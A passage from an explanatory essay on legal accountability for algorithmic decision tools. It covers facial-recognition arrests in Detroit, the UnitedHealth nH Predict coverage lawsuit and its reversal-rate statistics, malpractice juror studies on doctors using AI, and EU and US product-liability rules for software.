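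- Before they hold a line-up, they need independent evidence that links the person to the crime.
- Officers must receive training on the technology, including its higher error rates for people of colour.
- The department must review its cases since 2017 in which it used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

A court can enforce the agreement for four years. In *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation's Strongest Police Department Policy*, the ACLU calls the policy it negotiated the strongest police policy in the country. According to Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024), Williams and the ACLU did not get everything they had hoped for.

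The line-up rule is the most useful part for other operators. It bars a particular step, and a supervisor can check compliance by looking in the file for the independent evidence. Training and a reminder to use judgement would not have prevented the detective from doing the same thing again, since he probably thought he had confirmed the match. The review of old cases is also unusual, because most settlements only compensate the person who sued. This one obliged the department to look for others whom the same practice may have harmed.

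### UnitedHealth: an insurer's targets

Police in Spain and Detroit were free to depart from the software's output. In a lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, patients and their families allege that managers took away most of employees' freedom to do the same.

The case, *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, began in November 2023. It concerns Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays private insurers to cover mainly older people. Many patients need weeks of nursing or rehabilitation after a hospital stay. A tool called nH Predict estimates how long this care should last by comparing a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million patients. Gene Lokken, who was 91, had broken his leg and ankle. After the insurer stopped paying for his care, his family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month for about a year,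 until he died.

In their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the families allege that UnitedHealth told staff to keep nursing home stays within 1 percent of the length nH Predict projected, and that it disciplined and dismissed employees who departed from the projections. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1 percent is less than five hours. If the target applied to each patient, an employee who approved one extra day would have missed it. If it applied to an employee's average, the employee could extend one patient's stay only by shortening others. Either way, employees with the formal right to override nH Predict could have risked their jobs by using it.

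The families also allege that patients and doctors who asked for the nH Predict report were told it was proprietary. They say patients who won an appeal immediately faced new requests for their medical records so that the insurer could restart the process.

UnitedHealth disputes the allegations. Its subsidiary Optum says that nH Predict supports care and does not decide claims, and that qualified physicians decide what is medically necessary under Medicare's guidance, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's summary, *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. This defence makes the medical directors responsible for every refusal. It would be a good defence if the directors had the file, enough time and no reason to fear for their jobs, conditions covered by the second and third questions in the order of inquiry.

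In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. Two claims survived, one for breach of contract and one for breach of the duty of good faith that the law reads into contracts. They survived because UnitedHealth had promised in its policy documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, and it may have broken that promise if software made them instead. An insurer that advertises human review may therefore have to prove in court that the review took place. The judge also excused the families from completing Medicare's five-stage appeals process before suing.

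UnitedHealth then asked to limit the first round of evidence to whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in the plaintiffs' own cases. The court refused. On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over a much wider set of documents, some dating back to January 2017. As ArentFox Schiff describes the order, it covers:

- policies and training materials for these claims
- performance reviews and pay data for care coordinators and medical directors
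- documents that analyse nH Predict, and the savings that UnitedHealth expected when it bought the company behind it
- the work of its internal AI review board, including the members' names
- the names and contact details of staff who took part in refusing care to 300 patients

The performance reviews and pay data should show whether anyone was penalized for overriding the tool's recommendations. The review board's documents should show what the company knew.

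The company objected to producing records from before July 2019, when it started using nH Predict. The court wanted them as a baseline, and cited a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it adopted the tool. The company may have changed other policies at the same time, so the tool may not have caused the increase. Records from both periods could help distinguish between these explanations.

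The March order decides what UnitedHealth must disclose but doesn't rule on the families' claims. The documents won't be public, so even if the patients win compensation, they may never get the full explanation that accountability in Bovens's sense requires.

### What a 90 percent reversal rate measures

The families claim that nH Predict has a 90 percent error rate, because more than 90 percent of the refusals that patients appealed were reversed. They allege this "upon information and belief", which in American lawsuits means they believe it but do not yet have direct proof. Even if the reversal figure is right, it doesn't measure the tool's error rate.

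The first problem is that few patients appeal, about 0.2 percent according to the families. At that rate, 10,000 refusals would lead to 20 appeals, of which 18 would succeed. Nobody would have reconsidered the other 9,980, so the share of refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from 0.18 percent, if all of those were right, to 99.98 percent, if all were wrong.

The 0.2 percent figure also comes from a study of a different kind of insurance, the plans Americans buy through public marketplaces. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that Medicare Advantage patients appealed 11.7 percent of refused requests for advance approval in 2023, and that insurers partly or fully reversed 81.7 percent of the refusals that were appealed. Out of 10,000 refusals, that makes 1,170 appeals and about 956 reversals, so at least 9.6 percent of refusals did not stand. The true share of wrong refusals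 could be almost anything above that.

The appealed refusals may not resemble the rest. Patients with strong cases and determined doctors may be more likely to appeal, in which case the other refusals were right more often. But the sickest patients may be the least able to appeal, and some of them would have had the strongest cases.

A second problem is that refusals cover only some of the patients the tool assessed. Suppose nH Predict assessed 50,000 patients and the insurer refused care to 10,000 of them. If 9,000 of those refusals were wrong and every approval was right, the error rate across all patients would be 18 percent. A reversal can also happen because a doctor sent new records or the patient got worse, neither of which makes the original projection wrong.

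A blind second review of randomly chosen decisions, including approvals and refusals that nobody appealed, would give a better estimate. The 300 patients in the disclosure order could be a start if the court or the parties chose them at random.

The reversal rate is still a problem for UnitedHealth. If physicians made each decision, as the company maintains, then they were responsible for the refusals that were overturned on appeal. A careful reviewer with the whole file should have caught many of these before the patient appealed. The rate is therefore better evidence about the quality of the human review than about the accuracy of the software.

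Two other insurers face similar lawsuits. Patients sued Humana in Kentucky in December 2023 over the same tool, and Humana replied that it keeps a "human in the loop" and that only physicians refuse coverage. The Cigna case, filed in California in 2023, concerns simpler software called PxDx, which checks whether a test matches the patient's diagnosis. ProPublica had reported that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna says that PxDx is not AI, that it speeds up payment for common, inexpensive tests, and that patients have already had the test by then. The timing makes the harm financial in most cases, but it doesn't show that a doctor reviewed the claims. In March 2025 a federal judge let part of the case against Cigna proceed.

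### Doctors, malpractice and jurors

A patient who is injured after a doctor follows or rejects a recommendation may sue for malpractice. In most American states, the patient must prove that the doctor's care fell below what a reasonably competent doctor in the same field would have provided, and that this caused the injury. Expert witnesses usually explain the standard. English law is similar, but courts normally accept a practice that a responsible body of doctors supports if it also withstands logical analysis. The hospital often pays for its employees' mistakes, but the doctor still faces the lawsuit and perhaps a disciplinary board.

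The standard compares the doctor with other doctors, not with the software. In a 2019 JAMA article, Price, Gerke and Cohen considered software that correctly recommends an unusually high dose of a cancer drug. A doctor who rejects the advice and gives the usual dose will probably not be liable, even though the patient does worse. A doctor who follows similar advice when it is wrong may well be liable, because the dose was unusual. On their analysis, the law encourages doctors to use AI mainly to confirm what they would have done anyway. This could change if using the software becomes part of ordinary practice, because doctors would then have to explain why they ignored it.

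Courts have rarely tested any of this. Mello and Guha searched American cases for a 2024 article and found only 51 in which software had allegedly contributed to a physical injury, few of which involved modern AI. Researchers have therefore asked members of the public to act as jurors in invented cases.

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave each of 2,000 American adults one of four stories about a doctor choosing a drug dose for a cancer patient. An AI system recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. In every story, the patient was harmed. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision had been.

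When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice more favourably than those who rejected it. When it recommended an unusual dose, rejecting the advice and providing standard care did not give doctors similar protection. Participants seem to have valued both standard care and following the AI. Doctors who did both were safest, while for those who rejected an unusual recommendation, providing standard care counted in their favour and departing from the AI's advice counted against them.

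In a study by Bernstein and colleagues, *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (NEJM AI, 2025), participants read about a patient who was suing a radiologist for missing either a brain bleed (652 participants) or cancer (682 participants). The stories differed in whether the radiologist had used AI and what the AI had found. The table shows the share of participants who sided with the patient.

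| What participants read | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI flagged it and the radiologist disagreed | 72.9% | 78.7% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every row. Participants were clearly more likely to side with the patient when the radiologist had rejected a correct warning from the AI. Agreeing with a mistaken AI gave the radiologist little protection, as the differences between the first two rows could be due to chance.

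These results support part of the earlier argument that reviewers accept recommendations to avoid blame. A radiologist who thinks a flag is probably false can report it anyway, and somebody else will pay for the extra scan. Dismissing the flag carries a small risk of a lawsuit, which the flag makes harder to defend. Many radiologists will sensibly choose the scan. The pressure to accept a recommendation is therefore strongest when the software raises an alarm.

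The legal pressure to follow the software is much weaker when the software finds nothing. A radiologist who suspects a bleed that the AI missed has little to fear from reporting it, and can't count on the AI's result to excuse staying silent. The same should hold for a triage nurse who doubts a low-urgency score of 4. If nurses still leave such scores unchanged, fear of a malpractice verdict is probably not the main reason, and the hospital should look at workload and at how managers treat dissent.

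Bernstein and colleagues also found a possible remedy when they told some participants that half of the AI's flags were false. In the brain bleed case, this reduced the share who sided with the patient after the radiologist had rejected a flag from 73 to 49 percent. In the cancer case, the fall was smaller and could have been due to chance. An operator that measures its software's error rate may therefore be able to protect a reviewer who overrode the software for a good reason. Without that figure, jurors may assume that the software is nearly always right.

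Both studies asked individuals to react to short hypothetical cases. Real jurors hear expert witnesses, receive instructions from a judge and deliberate with one another. Most malpractice claims never reach a jury. But doctors' decisions depend on the liability they fear, and their insurers and lawyers may read these studies.

### The designer

So far, the defendants have been the state, a city and several insurers. A patient might instead sue the company that built the software, and Europe's rules for such claims are about to change.

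The EU's new Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that companies put on the market or into service after that date. The 1985 directive still applies to older systems, and lawyers have long disputed whether it covers software.

Under the new directive, an injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. Two provisions make this easier to prove. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence if the claim is plausible, and it must presume a defect if the company refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. A company can be liable for a defect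 it introduces in a later update, or for failing to supply an update needed for safety.

The most important rule for overrides is that a company's liability to the injured person does not shrink because someone else also contributed to the harm. If a defective sepsis alert fails to go off and a nurse carelessly misses the same signs, the patient can claim the full amount from the alert's designer, which may then try to recover a share from the hospital under national law. The designer therefore can't reduce its liability to the patient by arguing that the nurse should have overridden the software.

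But the directive covers only death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, so it doesn't cover a refused insurance payment by itself or a night in a police cell. It probably doesn't apply to VioGén either, since it concerns products supplied in the course of business, and the Spanish ministry supplies its system to its own police. A hospital that retrains a model may also take on the designer's liability, because retraining can count as substantially modifying the product.

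A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue operators as well as designers. If a hospital had broken a relevant duty of care, such as its duty to monitor the system, courts could in some circumstances have presumed that the breach caused the AI's harmful output. The European Commission proposed the directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. A patient who blames the hospital must therefore still rely on national law, and usually has to prove both that the hospital was at fault and that the fault caused the harm.

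Under the learned intermediary rule in the United States, the maker of a prescription drug or medical device normally satisfies its duty to warn patients by adequately warning their doctor, who knows them and can weigh the risks. Makers of medical AI can argue that a clinician who can override their software is in the same position. European patients do not face this defence in the same form.

The learned intermediary rule, which lets a drug maker meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctors, fits risk scores less well than drugs. A doctor warned that a drug is dangerous for people with kidney disease can check the patient's kidneys, but a doctor who receives a risk score with no reasons and no error rate for similar patients has nothing to check. The rule also depends on an adequate warning, and because it deals with failures to warn, it shouldn't excuse a defective design. If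 a company knows from its own tests that busy clinicians accept most wrong scores, the fact that the doctor could have overridden the score is a weak defense to a claim that the company should have designed the screen differently.

Some American claims fail before a court reaches that argument. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a mother sued over a risk assessment used in New Jersey bail decisions after a man released under it allegedly killed her son. A federal appeals court held that the assessment was not a product under the state's law because it was neither a physical object nor similar to one. Other judges have been more willing to apply product law to software. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against a chatbot maker after a teenager's suicide.

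Legislators can also remove particular defences. Since January 2026, California has barred companies that develop, modify or use AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that someone else was at fault, such as the clinician who accepted the recommendation.

Where the law is unclear, the contract between the software's designer and the hospital often determines who pays. The designer may require the hospital to cover any claim that arises from a clinician's use of the tool, and a hospital that agrees takes on the cost of errors it can't see. Under the new EU directive, such a clause can't reduce what the designer owes an injured patient, but it can still determine whether the designer or the hospital ultimately pays.
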